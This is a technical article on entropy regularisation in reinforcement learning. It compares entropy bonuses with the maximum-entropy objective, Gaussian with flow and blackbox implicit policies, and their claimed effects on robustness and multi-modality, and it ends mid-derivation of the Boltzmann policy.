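# Entropy regularisation with implicit policies in reinforcement learning: effects on robustness and multi-modality

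## Policies, entropy and the two ways of rewarding it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Entropy regularisation gives the program a small extra reward for acting randomly. Engineers use it mainly because a program that settles early on one way of acting may never try a better one. Some researchers credit it with two further benefits: robustness, meaning that the program's behaviour survives disturbances, and multi-modality, meaning that the program keeps several good solutions at once. Researchers disagree about how much these benefits come from the entropy itself and how much from the kind of probability distribution that the program draws its actions from. An implicit policy is one flexible way to define such a distribution, in which a neural network takes in random noise and outputs an action.

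### States, actions and returns

The learning program, or agent, interacts with its environment in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints). The agent takes an action $a_t$ (the torques at the motors) and receives a numerical reward $r_t$ (perhaps the distance covered). The environment then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$, and these probabilities are called its dynamics. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, or the probability density if actions are continuous. One run through the environment is called a trajectory, or episode.

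The return of a trajectory is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten steps away counts about 90% as much as an immediate one. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The agent has to estimate $Q^\pi$, usually with a second neural network called the critic.

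### Two estimators of the policy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the policy network. Training nudges $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$, and there are two standard ways to estimate that direction from samples. The score-function gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

The agent samples an action, observes the return, and makes the action more or less likely in proportion. This requires computing the density of the sampled action under the policy. The agent doesn't need to know how a slightly different action would have changed the return, so the method works with discrete actions, discontinuous rewards and unknown dynamics. However, *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that the estimator has high variance because it uses only the size of the return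 and ignores its slope with respect to the action.

The pathwise gradient does use the slope. It starts from a policy in the form of a sampler, $a = f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_t,\varepsilon)\,\nabla_a Q^\pi(s_t,a)\big|_{a=f_\theta(s_t,\varepsilon)}\big]\Big].$$

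Here the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action gives the direction in which to change the action, and the chain rule converts that into a change to the policy's parameters. The method requires a differentiable sampler and a learned $Q$ whose gradients are roughly right, but it doesn't require the policy's density.

The pathwise and score-function gradient estimates can differ greatly in variance. Suppose there is a single state and a one-dimensional action with return $-a^2$, and the policy is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The true gradient with respect to the mean is −2. The pathwise estimate from one sample is $-2a$, which averages −2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The score-function estimate, $-a^2(a-1)/0.01$, also averages −2, but its standard deviation is about 10.7. Subtracting a fixed baseline of −1 from the return, a common remedy, reduces this to about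 2.9.

These figures make the pathwise estimator look better than it would in practice, because they assume that the agent knows the exact slope. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on a two-dimensional test function. One Gaussian followed score-function gradients, and three followed pathwise gradients computed from the true function, an accurate learned model of it and an inaccurate learned model. All three pathwise runs were much steadier than the score-function run, but a gradient from a learned model leads to a good policy only if the model is accurate. Both estimators are widely used. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that learns only from fresh data, uses the score function. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) that reuses old data, uses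 the pathwise gradient.

### From Gaussian to implicit policies

For continuous actions, the usual choice is a Gaussian policy, $a = \mu_\theta(s) + \sigma_\theta(s)\,\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ standard normal, where the network outputs the mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\theta(s)$ for each state. The density has a simple formula, so either estimator works. But the distribution has only one peak, and the components of the action usually vary independently, so the policy cannot represent "push hard on both motors or on neither".

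*Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Agrawal, 2018) starts from the general form $a = f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)$, which includes the Gaussian as a special case. Even a simple $f$ can produce distributions that a Gaussian cannot. For example, $a = \tanh(10\varepsilon) + 0.3\varepsilon$ sends most positive noise to actions somewhat above 1 and most negative noise to actions somewhat below −1, which gives two separate peaks. A policy class is expressive if it can represent many-peaked, skewed or correlated distributions.

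A more expressive policy may lack a formula for its action density. The function just given is invertible, so each action comes from exactly one noise value, and a change of variables gives the density. With a general neural network, many noise values may lead to the same action, and the agent can then sample actions without being able to compute how probable they were. Diffusion policies, which turn noise into an action through many small denoising steps, have the same problem. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) notes that their action density, and therefore the ordinary score, is generally unavailable. Pathwise training is still possible in such cases, but entropy is harder to handle because its definition contains the density.

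### Entropy, discrete and continuous

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a finite set of actions, the entropy of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$. A policy that chooses among four actions with equal probability has entropy $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ (with natural logarithms), and a policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0, the lowest possible value.

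For continuous actions an integral replaces the sum:

$$\mathcal{H}_\theta(s) = -\int \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,da .$$

This version of entropy can be negative. A one-dimensional Gaussian, for example, has negative entropy once its standard deviation falls below about 0.24. A uniform distribution on an interval of width $w$ has density $1/w$ and entropy $\log w$, so actions spread evenly over $[-1,1]$ have entropy $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while actions spread evenly over a width of 0.1 have entropy $\log 0.1 \approx -2.30$. The two policies may differ only in units. Rescaling the motor command so that its full range covers 0.1 units instead of 2 lowers the entropy by $\log 20 \approx 3.00$ without changing what the robot does.

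Within a single state, such an offset has no effect because a constant has no gradient. It matters when the agent collects entropy as reward at every step and its actions also affect how long the episode lasts, because a positive constant then makes long episodes attractive. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) compared two versions of an algorithm on Atari video games and found that changing only such a constant made a big difference to the results. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) describes the opposite case, in which the entropy can start out negative because the action range is narrow, and the agent tends to end the episode too soon.

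A related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[\log p(a) - \log q(a)]$, measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from another distribution $q$. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and rescaling the actions does not change it.

### A bonus in the update or a term in the objective

An agent can receive credit for entropy in two ways, and most of the argument over entropy regularisation turns on the difference. Both use an entropy coefficient $\beta > 0$ to set the weight of entropy against reward (some papers write $\alpha$ or $\tau$). The simpler way adds an entropy bonus to the policy update. The other changes the goal itself to the maximum-entropy objective,

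$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \beta\,\mathcal{H}_\theta(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The directions in which the two methods move the parameters are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bonus:}\quad & \nabla_\theta J + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{H}_\theta(s_t)\Big]\\
\text{objective:}\quad & \nabla_\theta J + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{H}_\theta(s_t)\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\sum_{k>t}\gamma^k\,\mathcal{H}_\theta(s_k)\Big]
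\end{aligned}$$

The bonus leaves out the last term, which gives each action credit for the entropy of the states it leads to. The parameters affect expected entropy by setting how random the policy is in each state and by influencing which states the agent reaches. The bonus accounts only for the first effect or, as Tang and Agrawal put it, exchanges the expectation and the gradient. Schulman and colleagues liken the entropy term to a penalty for "mental effort", of which the bonus counts the immediate part and ignores the delayed part. They call the bonus "naive" and the version with the missing term "proper". Yu and colleagues call them "entropy cost" and "entropy reward" respectively, and add that the entropy cost does not favour one action over another because of where it leads.

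Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room with one exit and the right door to a room with four, and every route earns the same reward. With an entropy bonus, the trained agent takes each door half the time, which makes the first choice as random as possible. With the maximum-entropy objective and no discounting, it takes the right door four times in five, so that each of the five complete routes has probability 1/5. The total entropy along the route is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ under the bonus and $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ under the maximum-entropy objective. The value of $\beta$ makes no difference here because the rewards are equal. When rewards differ, $\beta$ determines how much reward the agent will give up for variety, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the objective reduces to the ordinary one.

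The bonus is easy to add to an existing algorithm. Tang and Agrawal note that the full objective has no simple, low-variance gradient estimate, so most work on it uses a critic. The critic learns a soft value, which counts future entropy as reward, and training moves the policy towards a Boltzmann policy, whose density is proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$.

### Four things called robustness

Claims that a policy is robust are hard to compare, because the word covers several kinds of disturbance. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, classify disturbances by the point at which they enter the exchange between agent and environment. Four kinds matter for entropy regularisation:

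- **Altered rewards.** The agent trains on one reward function and faces another, perhaps because the designer specified the goal slightly wrongly.
- **Altered dynamics.** The same action now has different consequences, because a robot's torso is 0.5 units long instead of 0.3, say, or an obstacle blocks the way.
- **Noisy observations.** The world behaves as before, but the agent sees a distorted version of the state.
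- **Noisy actions.** The agent chooses $a$ and the motors carry out something close to $a$.

Action noise is a special case of altered dynamics, since the motor error can be included in the transition probabilities. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that researchers sometimes use action noise as a stand-in for dynamics they have not modelled. Observation noise leaves the true state and the dynamics unchanged, but the agent loses information. In the continuous-control tests of *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), every agent withstood action disturbances to some degree, while disturbances to dynamics and observations did more harm.

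There is also a choice between the average case and the worst case. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the rewards $r'$ and dynamics $p'$ that hurt the policy most. Write $J(\pi; p', r')$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under that choice. The most robust policy is then the one with the highest value of

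$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{(p',r')\in U} J(\pi; p', r').$$

The adversary must stay within the robust set $U$, so a guarantee covers only what that set contains. Tang and Agrawal, by contrast, added random Gaussian noise to the observations and measured learning under it. A theorem about robustness to an adversary does not directly support an experiment on robustness to random noise.

### Several modes or several routes

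Multi-modality is ambiguous in a similar way. A policy is multi-modal if its action distribution has more than one separate peak, or mode, in some state. Trajectory diversity is variety in the routes or outcomes of whole episodes. In an experiment by Eysenbach and Levine, a maximum-entropy policy pushes a puck to its goal along many different routes, and some of them still work after the experimenters put an obstacle in the way. This demonstrates trajectory diversity, but a plot of the routes does not show how many peaks the action distribution has in any given state.

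A Gaussian policy can produce diverse trajectories even though its action distribution has only one peak in every state. For example, if a ball starts midway between two goals, the policy can draw a small first push from a Gaussian centred on zero and then keep pushing the ball in the direction it moved, so that half the episodes end at each goal. Random starting positions can have a similar effect even when the policy is deterministic. Conversely, a robot that steps left or right around a pebble and then rejoins its path has two modes in one state but hardly any variety in its routes. Showing that a policy is multi-modal therefore requires looking at the actions it samples from a fixed state, not just at whether the agent reaches several goals.

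Researchers hold three positions on what produces robustness and multi-modality. Tang and Agrawal maintain that a plain entropy bonus is enough if the policy is expressive. The maximum-entropy school, whose founding papers include *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), holds that the agent must also maximise entropy at future states. Sceptics, who can cite experiments by Yu and colleagues, answer that simple policies do well enough on most tasks and that adding entropy to the reward can lead an agent away from its intended task.

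## The view that an entropy bonus and an expressive policy are enough

Tang and Agrawal's argument starts from soft Q-learning, the algorithm that *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* introduced to optimise the maximum-entropy objective with policies of any shape. An agent that uses it has to train two networks. One estimates the soft value of each action, $Q(s,a)$, and its training target contains the soft value of the next state,

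$$V(s) = \beta \log \int \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\beta\big)\,da' .$$

This is an integral over every possible action, which the agent can only approximate by sampling. The other network turns noise into actions, which should follow the Boltzmann policy's distribution. The agent trains it by Stein variational gradient descent, which draws a batch of actions, moves each one towards higher $Q$, and pushes them apart so that they don't all settle on the same peak. Since $Q$ changes throughout training, the agent has to keep updating this network to match.

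Tang and Agrawal call this procedure "fairly complex" and propose a simpler one. Soft Q-learning differs from an ordinary policy-gradient agent both in counting future entropy and in replacing the Gaussian policy with a network that can represent almost any distribution. Its robustness and multi-modality might therefore come more from the policy class than from the objective. An entropy bonus can only widen a Gaussian policy, but it can also make an expressive policy split into several peaks or stretch in a direction along which the reward hardly changes. If the policy class explains these benefits, engineers could keep the simpler bonus, which works with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms.

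### What a Gaussian does with extra entropy

The argument is easiest to check in a bandit, a problem with a single state and a single decision. There are no future states, so the entropy bonus and the maximum-entropy objective are the same, and the Boltzmann policy is optimal for both. The result then depends only on how closely the policy class can approximate the Boltzmann policy.

Suppose the action has two components and the reward is $-a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a$, where $\Sigma$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The reward then falls slowly if both components move in the same direction and quickly if they move in opposite directions. Ignoring the edges of the action range, the Boltzmann policy is a Gaussian whose components have variance $\beta/2$ and correlation 0.9. The best Gaussian with independent components has standard deviations only 44% as large as the Boltzmann policy's.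 It falls short of the best achievable objective by about $0.83\beta$, so raising $\beta$ only increases the shortfall. In Tang and Agrawal's version of this test, their flow policy learned the correlation, but the independent Gaussian could not.

*Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) adds a case where the reward has two peaks. At entropy coefficients of 0.325 and above, the Gaussian policy had no stationary point, meaning no parameter setting where the gradient is zero. A mixture of Gaussians had stationary points up to 0.45, and between 0.225 and 0.3 its best stationary point earned more reward than the Gaussian's. The mixture could put one component on each peak, while the Gaussian settled between them. This supports Tang and Agrawal on the policy class, but the experiment is a bandit, so it cannot test whether an agent can safely ignore future entropy.

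### The flow policy

Tang and Agrawal propose two implicit policies. Their flow policy, which they call NFP for "normalizing flows policy", passes noise through a chain of invertible layers. The noise vector has as many components as the action, and the layers must be flexible but also cheap to invert. Tang and Agrawal use coupling layers, a design from earlier work on generative models. A coupling layer takes a vector $x$ with $m$ components, leaves the first $d$ unchanged, and uses them to decide how to rescale and shift the others:

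$$y_{1:d} = x_{1:d}, \qquad y_{d+1:m} = x_{d+1:m}\odot \exp\big(u(x_{1:d})\big) + v(x_{1:d}).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are small neural networks and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The layer is easy to invert because its output still contains $x_{1:d}$. One can recompute $u$ and $v$ from $x_{1:d}$, subtract the shift and divide by the scale, without inverting either network.

To get the density of an action, one also needs to know how much each layer stretches or squeezes volume. The determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, measures this. For a coupling layer the Jacobian is triangular:

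$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ * & \operatorname{diag}\big(\exp(u(x_{1:d}))\big)\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \exp\Big(\sum_j u_j(x_{1:d})\Big).$$

The block marked $*$ holds the complicated derivatives of $u$ and $v$. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so that block drops out and the cost grows only linearly with the number of action components. If $J_i$ is the Jacobian of layer $i$, the log-density of an action is

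$$\log \pi_\theta(a|s) = \log \rho_0(\varepsilon) - \sum_i \log\big|\det J_i\big| ,$$

where $\rho_0$ is the density of the noise and $\varepsilon$ is the one noise vector that leads to $a$.

As a two-component example of one layer, let the noise $(x_1,x_2)$ be standard normal, with $u=-1$ and $v(x_1)=x_1$. The layer outputs $y_1=x_1$ and $y_2 = 0.37x_2 + x_1$, so the two motors tend to push in the same direction. The Jacobian determinant is $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$. The noise vector $(1,0)$ has density 0.097 and becomes the action $(1,1)$ with density $0.097/0.37\approx 0.26$. If $v(x_1)=\tanh(10x_1)$, the density of the second component has two peaks, near 1 and −1.

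Since each layer leaves some components untouched, Tang and Agrawal reorder the components between layers and stack four layers $g_1,\dots,g_4$. The state enters only once, after the first layer:

$$a = g_4\circ g_3\circ g_2\big(L(s) + g_1(\varepsilon)\big).$$

The network $L$ has two hidden layers of 64 units and turns the state into a vector of the same length as the action. The networks $u$ and $v$ are much smaller, with three or six units per hidden layer. Adding $L(s)$ only shifts the noise, so without further layers the action distribution would have the same shape in every state. The three remaining layers bend different regions of space differently, so shifting the noise also changes the shape of the distribution. Tang and Agrawal concede that the additive form may limit the policy in theory, but found it expressive enough in practice. An action with only one component cannot be split,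 so in that case the policy reduces to a Gaussian of fixed width.

Because its density can be computed exactly, the flow policy can be used in algorithms built for Gaussian policies. Tang and Agrawal train it with PPO, which computes the ratio of an action's density under the new policy to its density under the old one, and clips it to discourage large changes. They estimate the entropy by averaging $-\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ over sampled actions.

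### The blackbox policy and its gradient

Tang and Agrawal's other design, the non-invertible blackbox policy (NBP), is an ordinary network from states to actions, with two hidden layers of 64 units and random weights. Each weight equals $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal, and training adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$. By default, $\sigma$ starts at about 0.018, and they found performance fairly sensitive to this starting value. The connections between the two hidden layers alone have $64\times 64 = 4096$ noisy weights, while the action of a simulated four-legged robot has eight components. A huge number of noise values therefore lead to the same action, which makes the action's density intractable.

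The network also applies dropout before the output layer, which switches off a random subset of the units. Tang and Agrawal recommend dropout as a natural way to get several modes, because with $h$ units feeding the output, the sum can take up to about $2^h$ values. That count overstates the effect, since a sum of many small random terms tends towards a single bell shape however many values it can take. Separate peaks appear when a few units contribute much more than the rest, so that switching one of them off moves the action a long way. Dropout therefore makes multi-modality possible, but training still has to find suitable weights.

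Without a density, the agent cannot use the score-function gradient. Tang and Agrawal prove that the pathwise gradient, in the form given earlier for a general sampler $a=f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)$, is valid for any implicit policy under mild conditions. The proof follows the one for deterministic policies. Write the value of a state as the average over noise of the action-value:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[Q^\pi(s, f_\theta(s,\varepsilon))\big].$$

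A small change in $\theta$ alters the action taken now and also every later action. Differentiating separates these effects:

$$\nabla_\theta V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)\,\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=f_\theta(s,\varepsilon)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nabla_\theta V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The last term is the same quantity one step later, so the formula applies to it again. Repeating this indefinitely leaves a sum of terms like the first over all the states the policy visits, weighted by $\gamma^t$ at step $t$. Averaging over starting states gives the theorem. The logarithm of the density never appears. If $f_\theta$ ignores the noise, the theorem reduces to the standard gradient for a deterministic policy.

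The proof differentiates the reward and the transition probabilities with respect to the action, so it assumes both vary smoothly with the action. The training algorithm also departs from the theorem by using a learned critic in place of $Q^\pi$ and drawing states from stored experience instead of from the current policy. It gets the entropy gradient from a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's actions from uniformly random ones.

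This algorithm trains the critic on a target of the reward plus the discounted value of the next action, without an entropy term. Entropy enters only in the policy update, which makes this a bonus method. Yu and colleagues later tested the same arrangement in soft actor-critic, calling it SACLite, and found that it performed as well as or better than the version that also includes entropy in the critic's target. Their result supports Tang and Agrawal's claim that the bonus is enough, but it is not evidence for expressive policies.

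### Flow policies in trust-region optimisation

A follow-up, *Boosting Trust Region Policy Optimization with Normalizing Flows Policy* (Tang and Agrawal, 2018), provides clearer evidence on the policy class. Tang and Agrawal point out that earlier work had changed both the policy class and the learning algorithm, which made it hard to tell where the gains came from. They kept the algorithm fixed and swapped in the flow policy.

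The algorithm was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Schulman, Levine and colleagues designed it in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) to prevent updates so large that the agent cannot recover from them. Each update maximises an estimate of the improvement in return while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, averaged over visited states, below a limit $\delta$.

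This limit allows a Gaussian policy to change very little. In Tang and Agrawal's illustration, the Gaussian is two-dimensional with standard deviation 0.1, and $\delta = 0.01$. If only the mean changes, it can move by about 0.014, a seventh of a standard deviation. If only the width changes, it can grow by about 7%. A more flexible policy can also move a fraction $p$ of its probability to a distant region. The KL divergence averages over the old policy's actions, so it penalises making them less likely, regardless of where the probability goes. The move therefore gives a divergence of about $-\log(1-p)$, and a limit of 0.01 allows the new policy to take distant actions about 1% of the time. Consistent with this, samples from the flow spread much further than samples from the Gaussian in Tang and Agrawal's plots at the same KL divergence. They suggest that this helps the agent to escape poor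 local solutions.

The flow policy usually beat the Gaussian on simulated robots with complicated dynamics. The table gives average returns over five runs, after ten million steps of TRPO training. "Gaussian + tanh" bounds the mean of the Gaussian, and the Beta distribution bounds the actions themselves.

| Task | Gaussian | Gaussian + tanh | Beta | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −76 ± 14 | −89 ± 13 | 2362 ± 305 | 1982 ± 407 |
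| HalfCheetah | 1576 ± 782 | 386 ± 78 | 1643 ± 819 | 2900 ± 554 |
| Humanoid | 1156 ± 153 | 6350 ± 486 | 3812 ± 1973 | 4270 ± 142 |
| Humanoid Standup | 137955 ± 9238 | 133558 ± 9238 | 111497 ± 15031 | 142568 ± 9296 |

The flow policy is the only one that ranks first or second in every row, but a Gaussian with a bounded mean got a much higher return on Humanoid, and the Beta distribution, which has a simple shape, did slightly better on Ant. On Ant, the plain Gaussian learned to leap forward, which earns reward quickly but ends the episode early, whereas the flow policy learned a slow, steady walk. Network size does not explain the difference, since the Gaussian tended to do worse with 128 hidden units per layer than with 32. The flow policy's advantage also held on harder tasks under ACKTR, a variant of TRPO that computes its updates differently.

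However, Tang and Agrawal report in their conclusion that they saw no similar gains with PPO. The follow-up therefore gives the original argument only limited support, because the original experiments used PPO to train the flow policy. Most likely, expressiveness helps when a strict KL limit would otherwise keep the policy from changing much. This explanation doesn't involve an entropy bonus. Tang and Agrawal also omitted the bonus ($\beta = 0$) on the standard locomotion tasks in the original experiments, and report that a positive $\beta$ made little difference there but made several modes more likely.

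### Newer flow policies

Two algorithms from 2026 revisit the combination with larger simulations. In *NFPO*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a four-layer coupling flow with PPO. This is nearly the same method as in 2018, though they believe theirs is the first flow policy for learning from fresh data. On a simulated humanoid, the plain version improved for a while and then crashed. The scale factor $\exp(u)$ has no upper limit, so the network could keep raising the density of actions that had worked well until the numbers overflowed. Replacing $u$ with $0.5\tanh(u)$, which keeps each layer's scale factor between 0.61 and 1.65, prevented the crash.

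Shi and colleagues then added an entropy bonus. It didn't significantly improve return and slowed learning on one task, so they left it out. Even without it, their policy took varied routes through a grid with sparse rewards, while a Gaussian policy trained with PPO took only the shortest route. Some of the diversity that Tang and Agrawal attribute to the combination may therefore come from the policy class alone.

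Yang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *PolicyFlow*, found a larger role for entropy. Their policy carries noise to an action along a continuous path, and computing its density is expensive. In place of an exact entropy bonus they use a term that nudges the path towards the way particles spread out in Brownian motion. The term applies at the states the agent visits and gives no credit for entropy later on, so it belongs with the bonus methods. They tested it on a task with six equally good goals around a central starting point, running each trained policy 1,000 times:

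- A Gaussian policy trained with PPO reached only some of the goals.
- Two other algorithms with expressive policies but no entropy term, FPO and DPPO, ended up at a few goals.
- PolicyFlow with an entropy bonus only on the Gaussian noise added to its final action did somewhat better.
- PolicyFlow with the Brownian term as well spread its runs most evenly over the goals.

The comparison between the two versions of PolicyFlow is more informative than the comparisons with FPO and DPPO, which differ from PolicyFlow in other ways too. It is good evidence for Tang and Agrawal's pairing of an entropy bonus with an expressive policy, at least for trajectory diversity on a symmetric task. An expressive policy can represent many solutions, but it may still lose most of them in training unless something rewards spread.

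### The lower-bound theorem

None of this explains why an agent can afford to ignore future entropy. Tang and Agrawal offer a theorem for that purpose. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy before an update and $\pi$ the policy after it. They define a surrogate objective that measures the new policy's entropy at the states the old policy visits:

$$J_{\text{surr}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathcal{H}_\pi(s_t)\Big].$$

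The gradient of $J_{\text{surr}}$ at the old policy is exactly the bonus update. The maximum-entropy objective differs only in averaging over the states that the new policy visits. The theorem states that if the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\delta$, then

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{surr}}(\pi) - \frac{\beta\gamma\sqrt{\delta}\,H_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad H_{\max} = \max_s |\mathcal{H}_\pi(s)| .$$

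Tang and Agrawal conclude that the bonus maximises a lower bound on the maximum-entropy objective, which would partly explain why it works so well.

The proof adapts an argument from TRPO in which both policies run side by side with shared randomness, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. If the KL divergence between them is at most $\delta$ in every state, they disagree with probability at most $\sqrt\delta$ per step. Until they first disagree, they are in the same state and their entropy terms cancel. The probability that they have disagreed by step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\sqrt\delta)^t$, and after that the entropies can differ by at most $2H_{\max}$. Adding up the discounted differences gives the error term.

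Tang and Agrawal do not put numbers into the bound, and the arithmetic from here on is not theirs. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, and $\delta = 0.01$, one of the limits in their follow-up. The error term is

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.1}{0.01^2}\,\beta H_{\max} = 990\,\beta H_{\max}.$$

But the discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so each policy's total entropy lies between $-100H_{\max}$ and $100H_{\max}$, and the two entropy terms can never differ by more than $200\beta H_{\max}$. A bound of $990\beta H_{\max}$ is therefore uninformative. It drops below $200\beta H_{\max}$ only when $\delta$ is less than about 0.0004, and at the follow-up's smaller limit of 0.001 it is still $313\beta H_{\max}$. The bound is this loose because the horizon is long. With a 10% chance of disagreeing at each step, the guaranteed probability that the policies have not yet disagreed falls to 35% after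 ten steps, while a discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to a hundred steps or more.

The theorem's constant also needs correcting, because it drops a factor of 2 that appears in the lemma in the paper's appendix. The factor comes from the possible difference of $2H_{\max}$. Restoring it doubles the error to $1980\beta H_{\max}$ and lowers the threshold for $\delta$ to about 0.0001. Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses in analysing TRPO, limits the chance of disagreement to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. This reduces the factor to about 1.4 and raises the threshold to about 0.0002. The original constant is valid if entropy has the same sign in every state, as it always does with discrete actions.

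Much of the looseness comes from the last line of the proof, which replaces an exact sum with a simpler and larger expression. Keeping the sum, with the factor 2 restored, gives an error of

$$\frac{2\beta\gamma\sqrt\delta\,H_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\sqrt\delta)},$$

or about $182\beta H_{\max}$ at the same settings. That is at least below 200, though not by much. Loose constants are common in results of this kind. Schulman, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty their own theory recommends would make the steps very small, and they use a looser KL constraint in practice.

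A further difficulty is that $H_{\max}$ has no upper limit, because the entropy of a continuous policy goes to minus infinity as the policy becomes deterministic. For eight independent Gaussian action components with standard deviation 0.001, $H_{\max}$ is already about 44. The guarantee is weakest for nearly deterministic policies, and training often ends with these. A design like that of Shi and colleagues would avoid this difficulty, because with standard normal noise and scale factors bounded as theirs are, four layers can change the entropy by at most about 1 per action component.

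The gap between the entropy-bonus and maximum-entropy objectives depends on how much entropy varies between states, not on $H_{\max}$ itself. Adding the same constant to the entropy of every state changes $H_{\max}$ but leaves the gap unchanged, provided that episodes don't end early. The standard Gaussian in the follow-up has one standard deviation per action component, shared across all states, so its entropy is the same everywhere and the gap is zero. A flow policy's entropy can change from state to state, so ignoring future entropy can matter for the expressive policies Tang and Agrawal recommend.

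### Small steps and the final policy

The theorem still supports the weaker claim that the error shrinks as $\delta$ does, and that the surrogate and the maximum-entropy objective have the same value in the limit of very small steps. But the error shrinks too slowly for the two methods to lead an agent to the same policy, however small its steps.

TRPO can guarantee improvement because it uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Under the old policy, advantages average to zero in every state, so visiting different states causes an error only to the extent that the new policy also acts differently in them. The error in TRPO's bound is therefore a product of two small changes and is proportional to $\delta$. The improvement from a small step is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, so a small enough step in the right direction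 is sure to help. Entropy does not average to zero in this way. Its error is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, like the improvement, so smaller steps do not make the improvement outweigh the error.

In the example of the two doors, one exit is behind the left door and four are behind the right. Suppose the agent already chooses evenly among the exits and currently takes the right door with probability 0.7. The bonus pushes that probability towards 0.5. A step to 0.69 raises the surrogate by $0.008\beta$, but it also makes the room with four exits less likely, which reduces future entropy by $0.014\beta$ when weighted by the bonus coefficient. The maximum-entropy objective therefore falls by about $0.006\beta$. Smaller steps reduce both effects proportionally, so the agent still moves away from 0.8, the best probability under the maximum-entropy objective, and settles at 0.5. Tang and Agrawal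 acknowledge that the two methods have different optimal solutions in general.

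## The view that entropy must be part of the long-run objective

Supporters of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning prefer the full objective because of this difference between the optimal solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Levine and colleagues call methods like the entropy bonus greedy for ignoring future entropy. They want an agent to learn all the ways of performing a task instead of only the best one. Such an agent should explore several promising options before committing to one, adapt more easily to a narrower task later, and have alternatives when something blocks its usual route.

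The full objective suits this aim because, without discounting, the entropies of the decisions add up to the entropy of the whole trajectory. This holds exactly if the starting state is fixed and the dynamics are deterministic. Random dynamics add uncertainty that the objective leaves out, so the agent is not rewarded for visiting states just because the environment is unpredictable there.

### Deriving the Boltzmann policy

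Take a single state and hold the action-values $Q(a)$ fixed. The agent wants the policy that maximises expected value plus weighted entropy,

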